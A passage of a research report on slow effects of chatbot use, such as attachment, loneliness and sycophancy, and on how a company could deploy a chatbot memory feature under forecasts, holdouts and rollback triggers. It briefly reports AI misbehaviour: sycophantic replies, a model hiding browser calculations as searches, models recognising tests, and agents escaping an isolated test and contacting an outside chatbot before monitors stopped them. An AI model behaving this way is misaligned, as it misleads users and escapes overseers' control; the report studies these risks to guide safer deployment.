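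Shi and colleagues call the process path-dependent because one experience of AI support makes the next more likely. That is plausible, but the two surveys can't show whether people with different early experiences would have different habits years later. The researchers also say it is hard to tell how far the process could go.

### Repetition and personalisation

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether a chatbot that remembers its users wins them over faster. Over five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day. One version had no personal information, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third received a summary of a questionnaire the user had filled in.

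People felt closer to all three versions as the week went on, by about 0.15 points per session. They rated the chatbots as more competent and useful, and became more willing to follow their advice. Personalisation made no detectable difference to closeness, competence or usefulness. A company that tested only a personalised chatbot for a week would have seen all these ratings rise and might have credited the personalisation.

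Repetition is the most likely cause of the rise, but the study can't fully isolate its effect because each day had a new topic and no group went without a chatbot.

Personalisation did have some effects:

- After the first session, people were less willing to follow advice from either personalised version. For the questionnaire version, about half of this gap had closed by the fifth day. The memory version had nothing to remember in the first session, so its gap may have come from its instructions to personalise.
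- The number of personal details people shared rose faster with the memory version, although they did not report more intimate conversations. A survey alone would have missed this.
- People who used the version without personal information or the memory version became less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those who used the questionnaire version stayed about as comfortable asking friends and experts as before.

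Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend. That explanation is a guess, but two ways of personalising a chatbot had different effects, so "personalisation" is too broad a category for a forecast.

### What one conversation would have predicted

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared repeated use with a single conversation more directly. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make its replies either more or less relationship-seeking, meaning warm, personal and likely to encourage a bond. In one trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of the model every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions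 a month later.

The table sets results from single sessions beside what happened with repeated use.

| After one session | With repeated use | Value as a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| People felt that a sycophantic chatbot understood them better (Ibrahim and colleagues) | The advantage lasted three weeks and grew | Good |
| They felt less need to discuss the matter further with a friend or relative | They spent as much time with others | Misleading |
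| They did not blame the other person in a conflict more | They were less satisfied with their social interactions | Missed the effect |
| Relationship-seeking chatbots were 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than relationship-avoiding ones (Kirk and colleagues) | The lead was 4 points by the 20th session | Right direction, far too large |
| They did not increase the wish for AI companionship a month later | After a month of use, the wish was about 6 points higher | Missed the effect |

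Shi and colleagues' five-minute experiments partly predicted the effects of longer use. The direction of their results held for a month of personal conversations, but a forecast based on them would have wrongly predicted a similar shift in people who discussed other things.

People's immediate reactions to a chatbot predicted the direction of their later reactions to it fairly well, but did not predict well how their wants or social lives would change. This pattern is tentative because it rests on only a handful of studies.

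Kirk and colleagues' results also show why it matters which reaction a company measures. As the month went on, people found the relationship-seeking chatbots less engaging but grew sadder when conversations ended. Overall, 23% of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

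### Loneliness and well-being

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, relationship-seeking chatbots had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after a month. They improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over time. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month in very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

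*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. It found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. If the two groups were equal in size, a trial this small would fail to detect a small effect, of 0.2 standard deviations, about three times in four.

There is also some evidence of benefit. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, people who chose an AI and got one rated the conversation higher than people who talked to a human listener did. Those who wanted a human but got an AI mostly did not, although the AI's replies were equally empathetic.

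In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most had used the assistants mainly for practical tasks. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. They also met more people in person, and some said they asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. General well-being did not change detectably.

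This is consistent with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that time with others stayed the same, because they compared two chatbots that took up similar amounts of time, while Zhao and colleagues compared having AI with not having it.

The loneliness result is modest and has weaknesses. People knew they were giving up AI, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, against 14% of the two-week group. Stopping AI use may also have different effects from never having started, as with X's feed algorithm. However, the difference was still 0.16 standard deviations two weeks after people could use AI again, so it was not just a brief reaction to the ban.

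*Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of companion chatbots to lower well-being among 439 users followed over time. The researchers did not assign people to use the chatbots, so unhappiness may have led to the use.

### A loop through the next model

If weeks of use change what people want, the change may also affect the feedback that companies train on, and so the next model. That model would then influence users. Researchers have measured parts of this loop but not the whole loop.

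| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Use changes preferences | Randomised trials of up to a month | Measured, mostly from self-reports |
| Changed preferences change feedback | Ratings of the same chatbot changed with repeated use, but nobody tested whether a new preference for AI was the cause | Mostly inferred |
| Feedback changes the next model | The GPT-4o update and training experiments on user approval | Measured, but not with feedback known to have changed through weeks of use |
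| The next model changes use again | Models released from 2023 to 2025 became steadily more relationship-seeking | Inferred, since the trend may have other causes |

The second link could weaken or strengthen the loop, depending on what a company trains on. Ratings given after each conversation would show that warmth appeals less to long-term users than to newcomers, but how often people return might suggest the opposite, because attachment grows while enjoyment fades.

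Asking for ratings later could also change the feedback. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate chatbot conversations immediately and again about two days later, when an email suggested they might have acted on the advice. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 fell. One participant had confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed. The study shows that delayed ratings can differ from immediate ones, but eight participants are too few to establish how often this happens.

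The feedback strength of the whole loop, β, is the product of the strengths of its links. If the loop has three links and each passes on half of any change, β is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, and by Hardt's formula the loop makes a change only 1.14 times as large in the long run. If each link passes on 90%, β is 0.73 and the change becomes 3.7 times as large. One weak link is enough to keep the loop weak, so the unmeasured link between preferences and feedback matters a great deal. New models also arrive months apart, so a trial lasting a few weeks can't cover even one full turn of the loop.

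### Measuring for longer

No trial described here followed people for years, and the trials differ on whether effects level off or keep growing. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the change in advice-seeking appeared early and then persisted, while in Zhao and colleagues' study, the difference in time spent socialising kept widening for two weeks. If the 0.19-point loss of social satisfaction over three weeks continued at the same rate, it would reach 3.3 points after a year, more than half the range of the scale. That is hardly plausible, but three weeks of data can't show where the growth would stop. Pandora's listeners, by comparison, took more than a year to adjust to extra adverts.

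The participants were also paid to talk on a schedule, often about set topics. People who use chatbots for their own reasons may stop sooner or use them far more. Several of the trials used GPT-4o, and newer models may be less sycophantic or better company. The chatbot in a five-year trial will be long out of date when the trial ends, though the results might still show how quickly people's habits change.

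Mitchell and colleagues propose combining three kinds of evidence. Randomised trials can identify causes, but they are short and participants know researchers are watching. Records of ordinary use capture more natural behaviour, but companies hold most of them, and events in users' lives can be mistaken for effects of the chatbot. Simulated users let researchers study harms that would be unethical to test on people, but long simulations drift into unrealistic situations and may miss new harms.

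They also want measurements to account for the time between conversations. Ten mentions of depressive thoughts in one conversation may reflect curiosity, while one mention a week for ten weeks may indicate a worsening problem. The amount of text could be the same in both cases, so a program that reads the messages without their dates could miss the difference.

Mitchell and colleagues would eventually use such measurements as reward signals in training. This could counter the incentive to seek immediate approval, but Goodhart's law would apply to them too. A model rewarded when its users write less about loneliness might make them less lonely or steer them away from the subject. To tell which had happened, researchers would still have to ask the users outside the chat.

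## How to deploy a system whose long-run effects are unknown

A company that wants to give its chatbot a memory can't wait for a five-year trial, but it can release the feature in a way that reveals slow effects sooner and keeps more of them reversible. Suppose a company with two million weekly users plans to launch this feature on 1 March 2027. The chatbot will keep notes on each user and read them before every reply. The company also trains each new model partly on users' ratings.

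### Mapping the loops

The company first lists the ways in which the chatbot's replies could change what the chatbot later receives.

| Loop | What happens | Time for one turn | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through memory | A reply affects what the user says next, and the notes record it | Hours or days | Test conversations in which the notes grow |
| Through the user | People confide more in a chatbot that remembers them, which gives it more to remember | Weeks or months | A long comparison with users who have no memory feature |
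| Through training | These users' ratings shape the next model | Months | Models trained with and without the ratings |
| Through other people | Users ask friends for less advice, and the friends turn to chatbots too | Months or years | A comparison of whole communities |

A simulation could run the memory loop hundreds of times before launch, but the training loop won't have completed even once by then. The company could later estimate the training loop's strength from two successive retrainings, as Hardt suggests.

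No experiment has tested whether companies make better forecasts when they list possible feedback loops. The argument for making a list is that it takes a few days and exposes gaps like the one at OpenAI in April 2025, when staff knew about the risk of sycophancy but no launch test measured it. A list can include only the loops that somebody thinks of, so it is very unlikely that one would have included a loop involving goblins.

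### Forecasts that can fail

Before launch, the company writes down what it expects, when it will check, and what result would prove the forecast wrong. "Memory will not harm users" is too vague to test because almost any result is compatible with it. The forecasts below compare people who have the memory feature with people who don't, and give differences in standard deviations (SD).

| Forecast | Date of check | Result that would refute it |
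|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 3% of replies will be sycophantic | 15 March 2027 | 3% or more in a random sample |
| People with memory will be as willing to ask friends for advice | 1 June 2027 | A fall of more than 0.05 SD |
| They will spend as much time with other people | 1 January 2028 | A fall of more than 0.05 SD |

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, from producing hateful content to deceiving users about its tools. They checked the predictions against conversations from days 7 to 21 after release. They had publicly registered a first set of predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release, and a revised set on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

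OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5 across several releases. For GPT-5.4, however, the predictions were no better overall than assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been under the previous model. They beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. The invented company should therefore compare the accuracy of its own forecasts with that of assuming nothing will change.

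Registration also made the researchers' mistakes visible. They had miscopied one earlier rate as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 268, which made their method look better than it was. They published the scores from before and after the correction. This is decent evidence that dated forecasts keep forecasters honest, but nobody has yet shown that they lead to better decisions about what to release.

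### Simulating users

Williams and colleagues made their predictions by replaying old conversations. They took real conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checked these replies for misbehaviour.

The researchers compared replaying with testing on difficult prompts that had caused trouble in the past. In 13 cases, some kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one release to the next. Replaying correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted 7. Most of the cases came from releases that the researchers analysed in retrospect, which is weaker evidence than a forecast.

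The method assumes that people will write to the new model what they wrote to the old one. To test this, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations and compared the results with those from the older conversations. Changing only the conversations never altered a rate by more than a factor of about 2.5.

Their worst error was much larger. They predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers can reduce.

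Over a few weeks, and between similar models, users' adaptation was therefore the smaller problem. This favours predictability, but the hypothetical company can't rely on it, because its old conversations contain no stored notes and the people in them had never used a chatbot that remembered them. The company would have to invent notes, simulate users who change over several weeks, and state how fast it assumes they change. If the programmers tell the simulated users to become more trusting, the simulation is no evidence that real users will.

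Rates of misbehaviour also drifted after release. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though OpenAI's changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. A single check two weeks after launch could easily fall in an unusual week.

The method can also miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million messages has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. If the company's two million users each send 50 messages a week, that failure will happen about ten times a week.

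Replaying real conversations helps when testing models that recognise tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests and 5.1% of replayed ones, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional tests. In November 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model often suspects it is being tested, which makes its real behaviour harder to predict (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

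Outsiders can run a less accurate version of the simulation. With public conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private data.

### Releasing in stages

The company gives memory first to its staff, then to 1% of users, 10%, half, and finally everyone, with two weeks between stages. A fault that shows up in the first few days then reaches 20,000 users instead of two million. This helps only if somebody measures the fault. OpenAI tried the sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small group first, but the group liked it, and OpenAI counted their approval in the update's favour.

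A staged release can't reveal effects that take longer to appear than the rollout lasts. If a memory feature is rolled out over six weeks, the first 1% of users will have had it for six weeks when it reaches everyone, but the average user will have had it for just over one week. If memory reduces the time people spend with others by 0.02 standard deviations a month, that time will have fallen by only about 0.03 standard deviations even for the earliest users.

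Effects on whole communities are also hard to see in the early stages of a rollout because, as with feed rankings, they spread beyond the people who have the new version. A teenager among the first 1% of users still has friends who are used to giving advice and asking for it. That may no longer be true if half the school later confides in chatbots.

Returning to the old version does not undo every harm. The company can delete its notes in a day, but it can't restore a friendship that someone ended on the chatbot's advice or a skill that someone stopped practising.

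### What laboratories do

OpenAI tightened the stages its models must pass through after its agents escaped from an isolated test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers training through public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the rules in detail. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

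| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, on isolated computers | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | Tests of the model's behaviour, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public | More tests, filters and investigation of misuse afterwards |

OpenAI treats the point when staff start using a model as a large change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. If there isn't enough evidence that the model is safe, the company may halt training or withhold the release. Outside organisations also test its most capable models before release.

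On 20 September, an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The incident is good evidence that monitoring can catch a fast, clear breach, but a model could pass all these checks and still make its users lonelier over a year.

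OpenAI also proposes stricter rules for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from reward signals. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that industries such as aviation use, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now.

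Outside scrutiny is growing too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that staff from four research organisations will work as "embedded assessors" at OpenAI, and that Anthropic has promised a similar programme. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had offered "employee-like access" in September, but according to Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

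Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI employees used an internal messaging channel to discuss the model's eagerness to validate users. Embedded assessors without access to that channel could have missed the clearest warning. OpenAI replied to its critics that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its arrangement with them. There is no evidence yet on whether embedded assessors find more than ordinary outside testers do.

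### The size of the holdout group

To detect slow effects, the invented company keeps some randomly chosen users on the version without memory, and compares them with an equal number who have it. The number of people it needs in each group is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. An effect of 0.2 SD therefore requires about 400 people per group. An effect of 0.02 SD requires about 40,000, because an effect a tenth of the size takes a hundred times as many people.

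Suppose again that the effect of memory grows by 0.02 SD a month.

| Time since launch | Effect | People needed per group | Chance of detection with 400 per group | With 40,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.01 SD | 157,000 | 5% | 29% |
| One month | 0.02 SD | 39,000 | 6% | 81% |
| Three months | 0.06 SD | 4,400 | 14% | Almost 100% |
| Ten months | 0.20 SD | 390 | 81% | Almost 100% |

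A two-week test with 400 people per group would detect this effect 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. A test with 157,000 people per group would probably detect it, but the company would see a difference of only 0.01 standard deviations and could reasonably ignore it. The company would have to measure the same groups again later to learn whether the effect was growing or had levelled off.

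The size of the holdout also determines whether its results can refute the company's forecasts. With 400 people per group, the margin of error is about ±0.14 SD, so a fall of 0.06 SD would not refute a forecast of no change. With 40,000 per group, the margin is ±0.014 SD, and the same fall would refute the forecast by June.

Some of the holdout should be people who have never used the feature, because removing it from existing users measures a different effect, as the experiment on X's feed showed. Both groups should get all other updates at the same time, so that they differ only in memory. But the comparison then misses any effect of memory that reaches both groups. For example, if people with memory rate flattering replies highly and the next model learns from their ratings, both groups get a more flattering model. To measure that change, the company would need a separate model trained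 without those ratings.

Some people will also stop answering the surveys. If 40% of each group do, 24,000 people remain, and the smallest effect the company can reliably detect rises from 0.020 to 0.026 SD. Dropout is a worse problem if different kinds of people leave the two groups, because a larger sample won't correct the resulting bias.

Of these steps, the long holdout has the best evidence, notably Pandora's advertising experiment. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a chatbot.

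### Tracking delayed outcomes

The company needs to decide in advance which outcomes matter most. If it tests 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% significance level and memory affects none of them, it still has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. It might choose two or three main outcomes, such as time spent with other people and willingness to ask friends for advice, and treat the rest as exploratory. It should collect the outcome data outside the chat. Until the long-run results are available, a surrogate index could turn early measurements into a provisional forecast.

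Suppose memory harms only the 2% of users who are most vulnerable, by 0.5 SD. The average over all users then moves by 0.01 SD, which a trial with even 40,000 people per group would usually miss. But each group would contain about 800 vulnerable people, and comparing 63 of them from each group would be enough to detect a 0.5 SD effect. The company has to identify these people before launch, for example with a questionnaire, because if it looks for a harmed group afterwards, it will probably find one by chance.

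Tracking effects over a long period has repeatedly changed the conclusions drawn about advertising and social media. The case for tracking chatbots this way still relies on argument and on trials that lasted weeks.

### Rollback triggers and the pace of change

A rollback trigger is a result that will make the company withdraw the feature or stop expanding it. The company sets it before launch, when nobody yet has a successful product to defend. For example, it might set the trigger at 3% or more sycophantic replies in a random sample of 10,000. If the true rate is 2%, chance will rarely push the sample's rate above 2.3%, so this trigger would seldom go off by mistake.

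Repeated checks need stricter limits. Ten monthly checks on separate samples, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have a 40% chance of producing at least one. With a risk of 0.5% per check, the chance is about 5%, but a real problem has to be larger, or last longer, before it sets off the trigger.

The argument for triggers comes mostly from failures of judgement, such as OpenAI's decision to release the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. In September 2026, the delay in stopping the agent came after the alarm. No study has compared launches with and without triggers. A trigger covers only what somebody chose to measure, so staff should also be able to stop a release for unlisted reasons.

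The company can also limit how often the chatbot changes. If users complete half of their adjustment to a new version in 40 days, they will have completed about 65% of it after 60 days. A company that releases a version every two months is therefore always measuring a mixture of reactions to the current version and to earlier ones. Changing few things at once also helps, because three changes can be combined in eight ways, which a company might manage to test, while ten can be combined in 1,024.

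Because small changes can add up, the company could also compare every version with the one from March 2027 and cap the total difference, somewhat like the limits in the FDA's change control plans. This kind of restraint has some theoretical support, since in Hardt's model a penalty on large predictions can stop retraining from diverging. How well it works for chatbots is unknown. Slow updates would also delay repairs, so urgent safety fixes should be exempt.

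### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He cited an early twentieth-century British royal commission that thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

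The invented company can remove the memory feature without much trouble in March 2027, when it knows little about the long-run effects. By January 2028, it may know that people who have the feature see their friends less. But by then those users have ten months of notes that they don't want to lose, and other companies may have built products that depend on the notes.

Collingridge's own answer was to rely less on forecasting and to favor decisions that are easy to correct, that do little harm if they are wrong, and whose errors show up quickly. For the chatbot, this would mean letting users export and delete their notes, and not letting other products depend on memory during the first year. But flexibility has drawbacks, and it doesn't help with harms that are irreversible from the start.

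Ibo van de Poel, in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), proposes treating the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. The experiment should meet conditions such as gradual scaling, monitoring, a real possibility of stopping, and the consent of the people involved. Most of the steps above help meet these conditions. Consent is the difficult one, because users can agree to take part, but the experiment also affects friends who have no way to agree and may lose a confidant.

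Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek argue in *Ethics from Within* (2019) that a technology can change the values by which people judge it. They studied online comments about Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, to see how people's ideas of privacy were shifting while the product was still new. Similarly, someone who has come to prefer a chatbot's advice may not mind talking with friends less often. The company should therefore ask both the holdout group and the users who have the memory feature whether they think such a change would be bad.

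The dilemma is also less severe for some effects than for others. OpenAI could have foreseen the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update and could reverse the update quickly. The severity depends on whether a company learns of an effect before people depend on the system, and the company has some control over that. With 40,000 people per group, the invented company would learn by June that its forecast about advice was wrong, if the effect there also grew by 0.02 SD a month. With 400 per group, it would probably not find out until the following January.

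### The costs of waiting and withholding

Caution has costs if the feature is good. Suppose memory saves each user five minutes a week.

| Decision | Time that users lose |
|---|---|
| Delay the launch for everyone by ten months | 7.2 million hours |
| Delay it for everyone by two weeks | 333,000 hours |
| Withhold memory from 40,000 people for ten months | 143,000 hours |
| Withhold it from 400 people for ten months | 1,400 hours |

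The large holdout gives up less than half as much as a two-week delay and provides far more information about slow effects. It also protects the people in it if memory turns out to be harmful. For this product, then, a long holdout seems a better precaution than a long delay. A delay would make sense if the feared harm were severe and irreversible, because a holdout would reveal the harm only after other people had suffered it.

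The calculation is different for a useful medical warning, for which a hospital may be able to justify only a smaller or shorter holdout, or none. The company's figures also assume that it already knows the benefit. If it doesn't, it will use the holdout to measure that benefit.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into use. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops.

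A system can be high-risk under the Act if Annex III lists its use or if it is a safety component of a product regulated under Annex I. The Annex III uses include hiring, credit scoring and some police work. An ordinary chatbot with memory isn't on the list, but a version sold to rank job applicants would be. Some systems with Annex III uses are exempt, such as those that only prepare an assessment. According to the text of the Act in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, the exemptions don't cover systems that profile people, and a chatbot that keeps notes on applicants probably does.

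The rule's wording doesn't make clear whether a model with fixed weights and a growing memory "continues to learn". The rule also covers only biased outputs that come back as inputs, which fits patrol forecasts or hiring records well, but not a chatbot that gradually draws people away from their friends.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Providers must follow a monitoring plan that forms part of the system's technical documentation, as the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX* sets out. One reason for this duty, according to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, is the risk from systems that keep learning. The article does not require a comparison group, so a provider could record every change in performance and still not know whether its system had caused it.

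The dates of application moved in July 2026, when European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act.

| | Stand-alone systems (Annex III) | Systems in regulated products (Annex I) |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15, feedback loops | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 72, monitoring | Unclear: 2 August 2026 or 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 for products in Section A |

The dates for Article 15 come from Data Protection Report (2026), and the date for monitoring products in Section A comes from Digital Policy Alert. The date for monitoring stand-alone systems is uncertain. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as covering the first three sections of Chapter III. The monitoring duty is in Article 72, which is in Chapter IX, so on that reading it already applies. But the postponed sections include the rules that define which systems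 are high-risk, so it is hard to see how an authority could enforce the duty before December 2027.

Article 15 has not yet applied to any system, and Article 72 has applied for four months at most, so it is still unsettled whether either reduces harm.
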